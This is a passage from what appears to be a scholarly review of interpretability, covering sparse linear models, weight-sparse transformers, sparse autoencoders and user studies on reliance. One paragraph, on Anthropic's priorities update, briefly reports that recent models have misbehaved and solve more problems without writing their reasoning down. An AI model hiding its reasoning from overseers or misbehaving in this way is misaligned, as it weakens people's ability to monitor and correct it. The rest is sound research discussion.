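Lundberg and colleagues conclude that trees can be more interpretable than linear models. This is true of the link between the features and the outcome but not of simulatability, since their procedure allowed up to 1,000 trees, which nobody would work through by hand. A generalized additive model (GAM) seems a better answer. The artificial outcome came from a straight line for age plus a curve for body mass index, so a GAM with two plots could represent it exactly. It would have fewer parts than the lasso model, but one of them would be more complicated, because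 the model needs a curve to be sparse in features.

A strong enough penalty would also have removed the irrelevant features. The researchers used a weaker one because they tuned it for accuracy, as most modellers do.

### Moving complexity into the features

Modellers can also try to make a linear model more accurate by giving it more elaborate features. The intensive-care study by Lipton and colleagues shows why this is tempting. Hospital staff measure some things every hour and others once a day, so the records are full of gaps. The gaps are informative because staff test more often when they are worried.

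A linear model can make little use of a simple marker for missing data. Suppose it multiplies heart rate by 0.02, records a missing heart rate as zero, and adds 2.4 whenever the marker is on. Since 0.02 × 120 = 2.4, every missing reading has the same effect as a heart rate of 120, whatever else is happening to the patient. Lipton and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network might instead infer from the other data that one patient's reading is missing because they went for a walk, and another's because of an emergency.

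To give logistic regression similar information, the researchers computed eight summaries of the gaps for each measurement and each of four time windows. They tried to keep the summaries simple and intuitive, and some are, such as whether anyone took the measurement at all. The standard deviation of the gap markers is less intuitive. It is highest when exactly half the readings are missing, and it is 0.4 both for a measurement that staff took in 20% of hours and for one that they took in 80%. A doctor could learn the definition in a minute but would struggle to explain what a positive weight on it means medically.

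These features improved the model, but they also changed what its weights represented. A logistic regression given only the summaries of the gaps scored 0.819, and one given the hourly measurements with the gaps filled in scored 0.820. Knowing which tests the staff had run was almost as useful as knowing the results. Many of the weights in the combined model must therefore reflect decisions by doctors and nurses at one hospital, and it would be a mistake to read them as facts about children's bodies.

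Lipton and colleagues ask how to weigh complex models against complex features. If people prefer a linear model because they can understand it, but it performs well only with features that are hard to understand, it may have lost its chief advantage. Their logistic regression wasn't sparse, because its penalty on squared weights removes no features. But limiting the number of features would increase the temptation to use complex ones. When a model may use only five features, each has to carry more information, and an easy way to achieve this is to combine several measurements into one feature. The rotation is the extreme case, in which a single feature contains the entire model.

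People who judge a model only by its final formula can miss much of this problem. A formula with five terms looks simple whether the terms are readings from a chart or outputs of a preprocessing program that nobody in the hospital has seen.

### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of sparse models can answer that most of these examples don't represent ordinary practice. Modellers rarely rotate their inputs, and if the features have clear names, a model with fewer of them is easier to check. Despite their criticism, Haufe and colleagues accept that sparse models can greatly reduce the number of features someone has to investigate.

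This reply is partly right. The examples of flu and blood pressure show that an expert has to find out how each feature came to be in the data and what else varies with it. If that takes ten minutes per feature, three features take half an hour and 200 take more than 33 hours. In practice the expert will check the three but not the 200. The screeners in Colorado had a similar problem when their tool displayed hundreds of features with little or no weight. Sokol and Vogt likewise regard small sparse models as inherently interpretable for people with the relevant technical and domain knowledge. But the parts get their meaning from that knowledge, and sparsity only keeps the number of features small enough for someone to check them all.

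Another problem with the reply is that the expert can't see which features training discarded. Someone who checks the model with a weight of 1.8 on floor area finds nothing about rooms in it, and so has no reason to ask whether floor area is a proxy for them. To catch this, they would need a list of the discarded features and their correlations with the features that training kept. Modellers could supply both with little effort.

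Haufe and colleagues argued that penalties such as lasso can't make the weights of a predictive model interpretable. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* disputes this using simulated data in which the true pattern was sparse. Because of noise, the sparse model was not the most accurate, so choosing the penalty by accuracy alone led to the wrong model. A criterion that also took the interpretability of the weights into account favoured the sparse model. This shows that a penalty can help when it matches the way the data arose. But the simulated pattern was sparse by design, so the result doesn't help anyone who is unsure whether the true pattern in their own data is sparse.

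The most general reply relies on Räz's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world with it. He uses this distinction to set aside the problems of engineered features and unstable weights. It works well for the weight of 1.8. In the one-feature model, an extra unit of floor area adds 1.8 to every prediction, and a reader who knows this understands that part of the model. The same is true of the positive weight on vaccination and the negative weight on age. The reader goes wrong by drawing conclusions from these weights about houses, vaccines or ageing.

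It works less well for engineered and rotated features. A reader can see that one more unit of z adds 5 to the prediction, but if they can't say what a unit of z is, they don't have an intuitive explanation of that part in Lipton's sense, even as a statement about the model. Räz could answer that the reader still grasps how the output depends on the input, which is the kind of understanding he set out to analyse. That is true, but it is equally true of a model with a single weight on "column 17". That answer would support the claim that people can understand how a sparse linear model behaves, but it gives no reason to think that the model's parts mean anything to them.

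## Neural networks in which sparsity is meant to produce meaningful parts

The argument that sparsity doesn't give a model's parts a meaning rests on the assumption that the modeller supplies the features and training only decides which to keep. But each unit in a neural network's middle layers computes a quantity that nobody chose in advance. Restricting how many connections the units have, or how many can be active at once, during training may change what those quantities are. Several groups have trained language models under such restrictions, hoping to get units that people can name. If this works, sparsity can help make a model's parts meaningful, as well as making the model shorter to run.

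### Why few connections might give each unit one job

Suppose a network that completes computer code uses two units, u and v, to track whether the current position is inside quotation marks (A) and whether it is inside a list (B). The obvious arrangement is u = A and v = B. But u = A + B and v = A − B would preserve the same information, since A = (u + v) / 2 and B = (u − v) / 2. Ordinary training does little to favor the first arrangement. In the second, anyone who inspected u would find that it responds to two unrelated things.

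The two arrangements differ in how many connections they need. A later unit that needs A has to read only u in the first arrangement, but both u and v in the second. With ten later units that need A and ten that need B, the first arrangement takes 20 connections and the second takes 40. If training allows few connections, the network does better by representing the two facts in separate units and using the other 20 connections elsewhere. Lasso's dependence on coordinates was a weakness when the modeller had fixed the features. Here the network learns its own coordinates, and the restriction favours those in which each unit represents one fact.

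This reasoning only favours separating the quantities that later units use separately, and people may not have separate words for those. If every later unit needed A + B, the sparsest arrangement would be a single unit for the sum, even if no programmer had a name for it. Whether the units mean anything to people is therefore an empirical question.

The online note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes limits on activity, which make each unit active only occasionally, from limits on connections, which set most weights to zero. Suppose only eight of several thousand units can be active at each point in a text. A unit that responded to both colours and verbs of speech would take up one of the eight places without indicating to later layers which of the two had occurred. Specialised units would use the eight places more efficiently.

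### How OpenAI trained and pruned a sparse network

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the best-known attempt to limit connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformer language models on Python code. These models read text as tokens (words, fragments or symbols) and predict the next one. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, whose entries are called channels. Its layers read from the channels and add their results back. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of units called neurons process the information at each token.

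Training began with no weights forced to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank during the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also mildly limited activity, letting only about a quarter of the values at each point be non-zero, so the results don't come from the limit on weights alone.

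They then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. The program attached an on-off switch to every neuron, attention channel and point of reading or writing. A part that is switched off stays at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The program adjusted the switches to keep both the errors and the number of active parts low. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

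Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. A circuit still did its task when the researchers switched off everything else, and performance on the task collapsed when they switched off only the circuit. The second test matters because a network might contain several mechanisms for the same task, and the search might have found a minor one.

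The 16-fold figure measures circuit size. A circuit with few connections is easier to run by hand, but the number of connections doesn't show whether anyone can say what the circuit's parts do. The researchers acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for what they want, and then analyzed three circuits by hand, which took roughly one working day each.

### A circuit that people could read

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. It works in two steps:

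1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

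In simplified numbers, the first neuron is 1 at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else, and the second is +1 or −1 at the opening mark. The head therefore copies +1 or −1, and the sign gives the answer. A person could work through this on paper and say what each step is for, so the circuit is both simulatable and decomposable for this one task.

A second circuit gives better evidence that the parts have the meanings the researchers assigned to them. It determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Longer text dilutes the average, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and the full network did. They also made it close a simple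 list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability made the mistake with long lists too. Knowing what the parts did gave the researchers the kind of foresight De Regt and Dieks meant by recognising consequences without exact calculation.

But the researchers chose these circuits because they looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, and some of its parts serve other functions elsewhere in the training text. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers could only partly interpret the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in which a member of the same team argues for trying to understand networks fully, concedes that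 randomly chosen neurons and connections are far less interpretable than those in the circuits.

### When the circuit misdescribes the network

A readable circuit may also differ from what the network does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and found that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. But the search for circuits also found one for a rule that no model could have learned from the stories. The original task was to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the right answers with "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about ten parts.

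In another case, a part separated questions from statements inside the circuit but not in the full network. Drori also used sentences with two names, in which the pronoun had to match the first name. The sentences in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 met the target, and many of those produced circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got such sentences right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on that method.

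Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, but used a harsher version of the method that set inactive parts to zero instead of to their averages. To assess decomposability, researchers have to check whether a part's meaning in an extracted circuit holds in the whole network. Gao and colleagues did this when they tested their prediction about long lists on the unpruned model.

### Testing one weight at a time

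Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights in the full network rather than extracted circuits. They set one non-zero weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the predictions change most. A language model then uses those places to write up to 100 short computer functions, each specifying when the weight should matter. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the best description was that the current token is "import" or "from", which Python programmers use to load existing code.

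Each description has to pass two checks. For the first, called recovery, the researchers leave the weight switched on only where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss)

The second check, called inverse, uses the same formula with the weight on only where the description does not apply. A perfect description has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Removing the "import" weight everywhere raised the loss by 0.00042. Switching it back on at the two words undid the whole increase, and switching it on everywhere else undid none of it. To pass, a description needs a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it may apply to no more than half of the text. Without that last condition, "every token" would pass for any weight. (The two checks overlap. If a weight's effects at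 different tokens simply added up, recovery and inverse would always sum to 1. They can differ because a change at one token also affects later ones.)

The researchers then scored the chosen descriptions on text that had not been used to write them. Under the strictest version, a weight counts only if its average score over ten new passages is reliably above the threshold.

| Model | Trained to be sparse | Non-zero weights that passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten stretches |
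|---|---|---|---|
| Code model of Gao and colleagues | Yes | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model of Drori | Yes | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model with the same design | No | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | No | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models.)

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Limiting the number of connections raised the share of weights with a reliable description more than sixfold. This is the most direct evidence that sparse training affects what the parts do and not only how many there are.

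Even so, about 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse story model failed. Some may have a meaning that the test couldn't capture, because the functions mostly look at a few neighbouring tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a description states when a weight matters, not what it computes. Someone who knows only that a weight matters at the word "import" doesn't know which prediction it raises or why.

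They also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, and conclude that the great majority of the parameters in these models have an explanation. If 99% of weights are zero and 15% of the others pass, then 99.15% of all weights count as interpretable. But a zero weight is a missing connection, so there is nothing to understand. By the same method, a house-price model with 197 zero weights and three nonzero weights on anonymous columns would be 98.5% interpretable.

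One of their case studies shows how much the choice of part matters. A neuron in the OpenAI model seems to detect digits. It has nine non-zero incoming weights, and the descriptions of several of them distinguish numbers with one, two or three digits. The label "detects digits" is correct for the neuron as a whole but leaves out most of what its weights contribute.

### Looking for meaningful units in dense networks

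Most people who want to understand a language model have a dense one that someone else trained. Its neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons, much like u = A + B above.

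Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a list of values from inside the first, say 256 numbers, into a much longer list, say 8,192 numbers, one for each of its units. It keeps only the few largest and sets the rest to zero, and it is trained to rebuild the original 256 from those that remain. Researchers then label each unit based on the texts that activate it. Allowing only a few units to be active at once is supposed to make each unit stand for one thing.

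Normally nobody can check whether these are the units the network really uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by training a small language model on children's stories and allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They first tested whether its neurons had meanings. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text as well as the sparse one. Limiting how many neurons could be active therefore made them easier to label, just as limiting connections made weights easier to describe.

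The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving it the correct number of units and the correct number of active ones. They matched each real neuron to the closest unit in the autoencoder and measured how well the two lined up, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.465, equivalent to an angle of about 62 degrees. This is a poor result, because the autoencoder was given numbers that would be unknown in real applications. Transcoders, a related method that imitates what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding its output, reached 0.709.

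Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a plausible explanation isn't by itself evidence of what a trained network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists further failures, including duplicate units and units that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. This instability is a problem for decomposability, because the parts a reader learns to interpret may not appear in the next run.

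A more radical criticism is that dense networks may not need untangling. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's ordinary neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the units of an autoencoder do. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, he estimates that about 90% of the sides he examined have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are still not understood. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. He presents his view as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing.

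If Cammarata is right, nobody has to impose sparsity to get meaningful neurons, though sparsity may still be part of why they are meaningful. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related work by Goodfire, Cammarata's company, in which researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activity from models and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce a good deal of sparsity on its own.

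Three differences may explain the gap between Cammarata's 90% and the 0.4% of weights that passed in Pythia-70m. The models differ greatly in size, and a reader's judgement about strong activations is easier to satisfy than a formula that tests predictions. The two studies also examined different parts. A neuron can have one main job even if most of its thousands of incoming weights each make a small contribution that nobody could describe on its own. As with additive models built from small neural networks, whether the model is decomposable depends on whether the weights count as parts.

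### Readable parts in a network nobody could run

Sparsity easily made the small models in earlier sections simulatable, but it was difficult to ensure that their parts had meaning. Many parts of a sparse transformer now have a meaning, but nobody could run the model by hand. Gao and colleagues report difficulty keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. At one multiplication per second, a model with ten million non-zero weights would take almost 116 days to process a single token. Keeping only one in 1,000 weights of a billion-weight model would still leave a million, or more than 11 days of work per token.

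One of their results shows the difference between simulatability and decomposability. When they made a model wider but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the model predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. A person running the whole model by hand would still have had about as many multiplications to do, but each unit had fewer connections because they were spread over more units.

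At a given size, a model with sparser weights is worse at predicting code. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, partly because modern chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with translations between the two, so that a change to a readable part of the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model by splitting each table of weights in an already trained model into two sparse tables whose product is close to the original. They mainly measure how few units and connections a circuit needs, so their results are again stronger evidence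 that the circuits are small than that their parts are meaningful.

Understanding many parts of a network also doesn't add up to understanding the whole. A commenter on the essay about full understanding argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter adds that holding only the detail relevant to one question wouldn't help, because to be certain of the answer, one would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else that could change it. In an additive model the other terms cancel, so one curve can be read alone with complete confidence, but the parts of a network can't be read separately with that certainty.

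In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the main groups searching for readable parts, announced that it had changed its priorities. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that safety work already needs interpretability, because recent models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating and solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two well-resourced groups therefore no longer treat full decomposition as their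 main goal, though neither decision proves that it is impossible.

Some newer tools do not break a model into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal state in ordinary sentences, and a second to rebuild that state from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training. Each description interprets the whole state at one moment but does not explain how the model computed it. In Lipton's terms, this is closer to post-hoc explanation than to simulatability or decomposability.

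### What this changes in the argument about sparsity

Limiting the number of parts doesn't guarantee that any of them has a meaning. But when a network creates its own units, the limit influences what those units are, and the comparison between the two story models suggests that this influence is considerable. So sparsity can make meaningful parts more likely, as long as it acts while the network is forming them. Someone still has to check each part, and most of the weights checked so far have failed.

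The other half of the claim, that sparsity makes a network simulatable, also needs a condition. Whether a person can work through the network by hand depends on how many non-zero weights remain, not on their share of the original total.

The successes may also depend on the inputs. People could recognise a quotation-mark detector because quotation marks are familiar, and every model in these experiments processed ordinary text or code. The same training on a table with 200 unnamed columns might still produce units that each have one function, but a unit that responded only to high values in column 17 would be no easier to name than the column itself.

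## Whether either kind of transparency helps people rely on a model and catch its mistakes

People who use a model at work want to make better decisions with it, and they hope that transparency will help them know when to trust it. Researchers have tested this with models small enough to run by hand, and the results have been mostly disappointing. They have hardly tested whether it helps people to understand what each part of a model means.

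### Three things called trust

"Trusting" a model can mean feeling confident in it, following it when it is right, or overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, and distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or trust it highly without assessing its advice. Reliance is appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

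Overall accuracy can hide how well people catch a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis is right 90 times but catches no mistakes. A second doctor, who accepts 80 of the 90 correct diagnoses and overrides eight of the ten wrong ones, is far better at catching mistakes but is right only 88 times. An experiment on reliance therefore has to record separately what people do when the model is right and when it is wrong.

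### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan and their co-authors did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The model used either all eight or only two of them, and its weights were either visible or hidden, which made four versions. The two-feature model was:

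price = 350,000 × (number of bathrooms) + 1,000 × (floor area in square feet) − 260,000

The eight-feature model gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights as the two-feature model did. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Differences in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from what it predicted.

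In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-feature model gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. This is far too high, since few buyers would pay an extra $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom home. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model put it at $1,190,000. (This was the exception, because the eight-feature model's price was about $90,000 lower.)

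The table gives the main results. The t and F values measure how large a difference is relative to the random variation in the data, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect.

| Experiment | People | Guessing the output: visible two-feature model against the other versions | Following on ordinary apartments: visible two-feature against hidden eight-feature model | Correcting the three-bathroom price: visible against hidden weights |
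|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Better: t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001 | No significant difference: t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5 | Worse: F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003 |
| 2. Typical US prices | 750 | Better: t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001 | No significant difference: t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626 | Worse: t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not measured | No significant difference: t(798) = −0.87, p = 0.384 | No significant difference: t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847 |
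| 4. Without a warning | 397 | Not measured | Not tested | Worse: t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001 |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | Not measured | Not tested | No significant difference: t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996 |

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its output, which they could work out in four steps. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, below even those who saw no weights. They could have calculated the exact answer in 16 steps, but presumably few did.

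Being better able to guess a model's predictions didn't lead participants to follow them more closely. Doing so would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model's predictions were more accurate than their final estimates. In the first experiment, participants reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment, which divided all prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

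Seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its large errors. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. The effect was small. The variances reported for the first experiment imply a gap of about $37,000 on a predicted price of $1.5 million. The evidence is less clear for the two-bathroom apartment, where people who saw the weights were not significantly closer to the model's prediction in either experiment but were further from the actual selling price in both.

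Having any model had a similar drawback. In the first two experiments, a group that estimated prices without a model did worse than the other groups on ordinary apartments but better on the two-bathroom apartment.

### Why seeing the weights might hide a mistake

In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

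weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 300,000 / 600,000 = 0.5. Weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model either (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205).

That comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the weights, so it can hide opposite effects. The appendix tests each factor separately, and the signs of the other results show the direction of visibility's effect. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights made predictions slightly further from the model's on ordinary apartments (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). In the third, people who saw the weights relied more on the model's advice (F(1, 818) = 10.47, p = 0.001).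 Visibility may therefore affect how closely people follow a model, but not in a consistent direction.

The harm from visible weights disappeared in the third experiment. The researchers suggest that people who price an apartment themselves are more likely to notice that it is odd. Another explanation they considered is that participants in the first two experiments could see their own guess of the model's output while giving their final estimate. Those who understood the model well had guessed a high number, and seeing it may have pulled their estimate up.

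The fourth experiment therefore left out the guessing task. It used only the two-feature model and showed some participants a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the price less when there was no message, but this difference disappeared when the message was shown. The pattern was the same for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p < 0.001 without the message and p = 0.101 with it).

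The researchers take this as a sign of information overload, in which the displayed weights distract people from the apartment itself. This is plausible, but two weights are not much information, and the message told everyone where to look, so it might have removed the difference whatever its cause. Another possibility is that people adopt the model's way of thinking. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who saw the two weights gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction before they had seen it (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these participants had absorbed the weights from earlier examples. Someone who has learned to count $350,000 per bathroom can no longer independently check a model that makes the same mistake.

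### Familiar features in every version

Every participant knew what a bathroom is, so these experiments are a good test of simulatability but can't show what difference familiar inputs make.

These results show that a model can have both properties and still not help people catch its mistakes. The visible two-feature model was easy to run, and each of its weights had a plain meaning in dollars, yet people who saw it were worse at correcting its largest error. The clue to that error was the number of bedrooms, which the model ignored. A person could understand every part of the model and still miss the error, because noticing it required comparing the model with a fact outside it.

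The same weights were very useful to the researchers, who could see from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency helped people who had time to look for weaknesses in the model, but it didn't help those pricing one apartment after another.

The researchers acknowledge that other models, tasks or users might give different results. Some details of these models may also have affected the results. The eight-feature model, for example, had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which corrected for the rooms already counted as bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have thought the negative weight was a mistake and so followed the model less.

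### Programs with meaningful and meaningless names

The best evidence on meaning comes from the 2017 experiment with logical rules that an earlier section mentioned for its answer times. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave students short logic programs that define family relations. One program states that p holds between X and Y if X is the father of some Z, and Z is the father or mother of Y, so p means "grandfather". Half of the design used the words "father" and "mother". The other half kept the same logic but replaced those words with q1 and q2, and the people's names with strings of letters.

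The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in the programming language. They answered seven questions about each of four programs, for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, such as whether the relation p holds between two particular people. Average scores were higher with meaningful names for all four programs, but the difference was significant only for grandfather (1.55 points out of seven, p = 0.03) and close to significant for great-grandparent (1.12 points, p = 0.069). In a pilot with 16 computer science students who knew the language well, 13 answered everything correctly, and the names made no difference.

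After or before the questions, participants also had to say what p meant. Those who named it correctly scored higher:

| Program | Average score of those who named p correctly | Average score of those who named it incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

This doesn't prove that finding a meaning improves performance, since anyone who understands a program is more likely both to name it and to answer correctly. Asking participants to name p before answering did not generally improve their performance. But some students in the pilot wrote names next to the symbols without being told to, probably because this made the questions easier.

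The questions tested whether people could apply a program to new cases, so the experiment measured something close to simulatability. It suggests that understanding what a model means can help people run it, although they can also run it without that understanding. Part of the benefit may be that a student who recognises p as "grandfather" can skip the calculation, look at the family tree and answer from what they already know. This works only if the program actually defines that relation. A reader who recognised a familiar idea in a slightly faulty program might answer from the idea and overlook the fault.

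Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, report the experiment again, along with a second one in which people could not work out a relation from examples but could correctly apply a definition a computer had learned. Muggleton and colleagues call a name public for a group if everyone in the group already has the concept, and private otherwise. So meaning depends on the reader, as it does for decomposability. But the programs in the naming experiment gave no wrong advice, so participants had no mistakes to override.

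### Curves and diagrams that people can read

GAMs are a natural test of decomposability because people can read their curves one at a time. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) trained a GAM to predict hourly bicycle rentals from six features, such as temperature and time of day. In a preregistered study, 280 people made 20 predictions each and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Only some saw the model's curves. The researchers also varied how much people could change the model's predictions: not at all, by up to 50 bicycles, or freely.

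The 180 people in the two restricted groups had to decide once whether to use the model, before seeing any of the 20 predictions. Seeing the curves raised the share who chose it modestly, but not significantly. Being allowed to adjust the predictions had a significant effect. A sample of this size could easily miss a small benefit from the curves. The decision also measures willingness to use the model at all, which is closer to confidence in the model than to the ability to tell good predictions from bad ones.

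Of the 280 participants, 68 were more accurate than the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. That group includes both people who saw the curves and people who didn't, so its accuracy can't be credited to transparency. Bohlen and colleagues chose the six features because most people understand how weather and time affect cycling, so again nobody worked with meaningless inputs.

Even a simple diagram of familiar features can mislead people. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies with 168 people each. Education workers saw models that predicted which students would fail, and real estate workers saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box. Some black boxes came with SHAP, a post-hoc method that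 shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants were asked to predict a model's output and then name its most important feature overall.

Many people misjudged which feature had the most influence in the tree. They tended to choose the feature in the first question, at the root, or one at the end of a branch. A feature that the tree uses several times further down can have more influence in total than the one at the root, even though every case passes through the root. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose the living area, 24 the area above ground, 20 the house's grade and two its view, so at least 46 were wrong whichever answer was correct. Of the 84 who saw the linear regression, 71 chose the house's grade. All participants had also received information about which features mattered most, so those who misread the tree had the right answer available but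 relied on the diagram instead.

Sokol and Vogt cite this as an example of transparency that misleads people who don't know how to interpret it. Even when a tree is easy to run and each of its questions has a clear meaning, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion about the tree as a whole.

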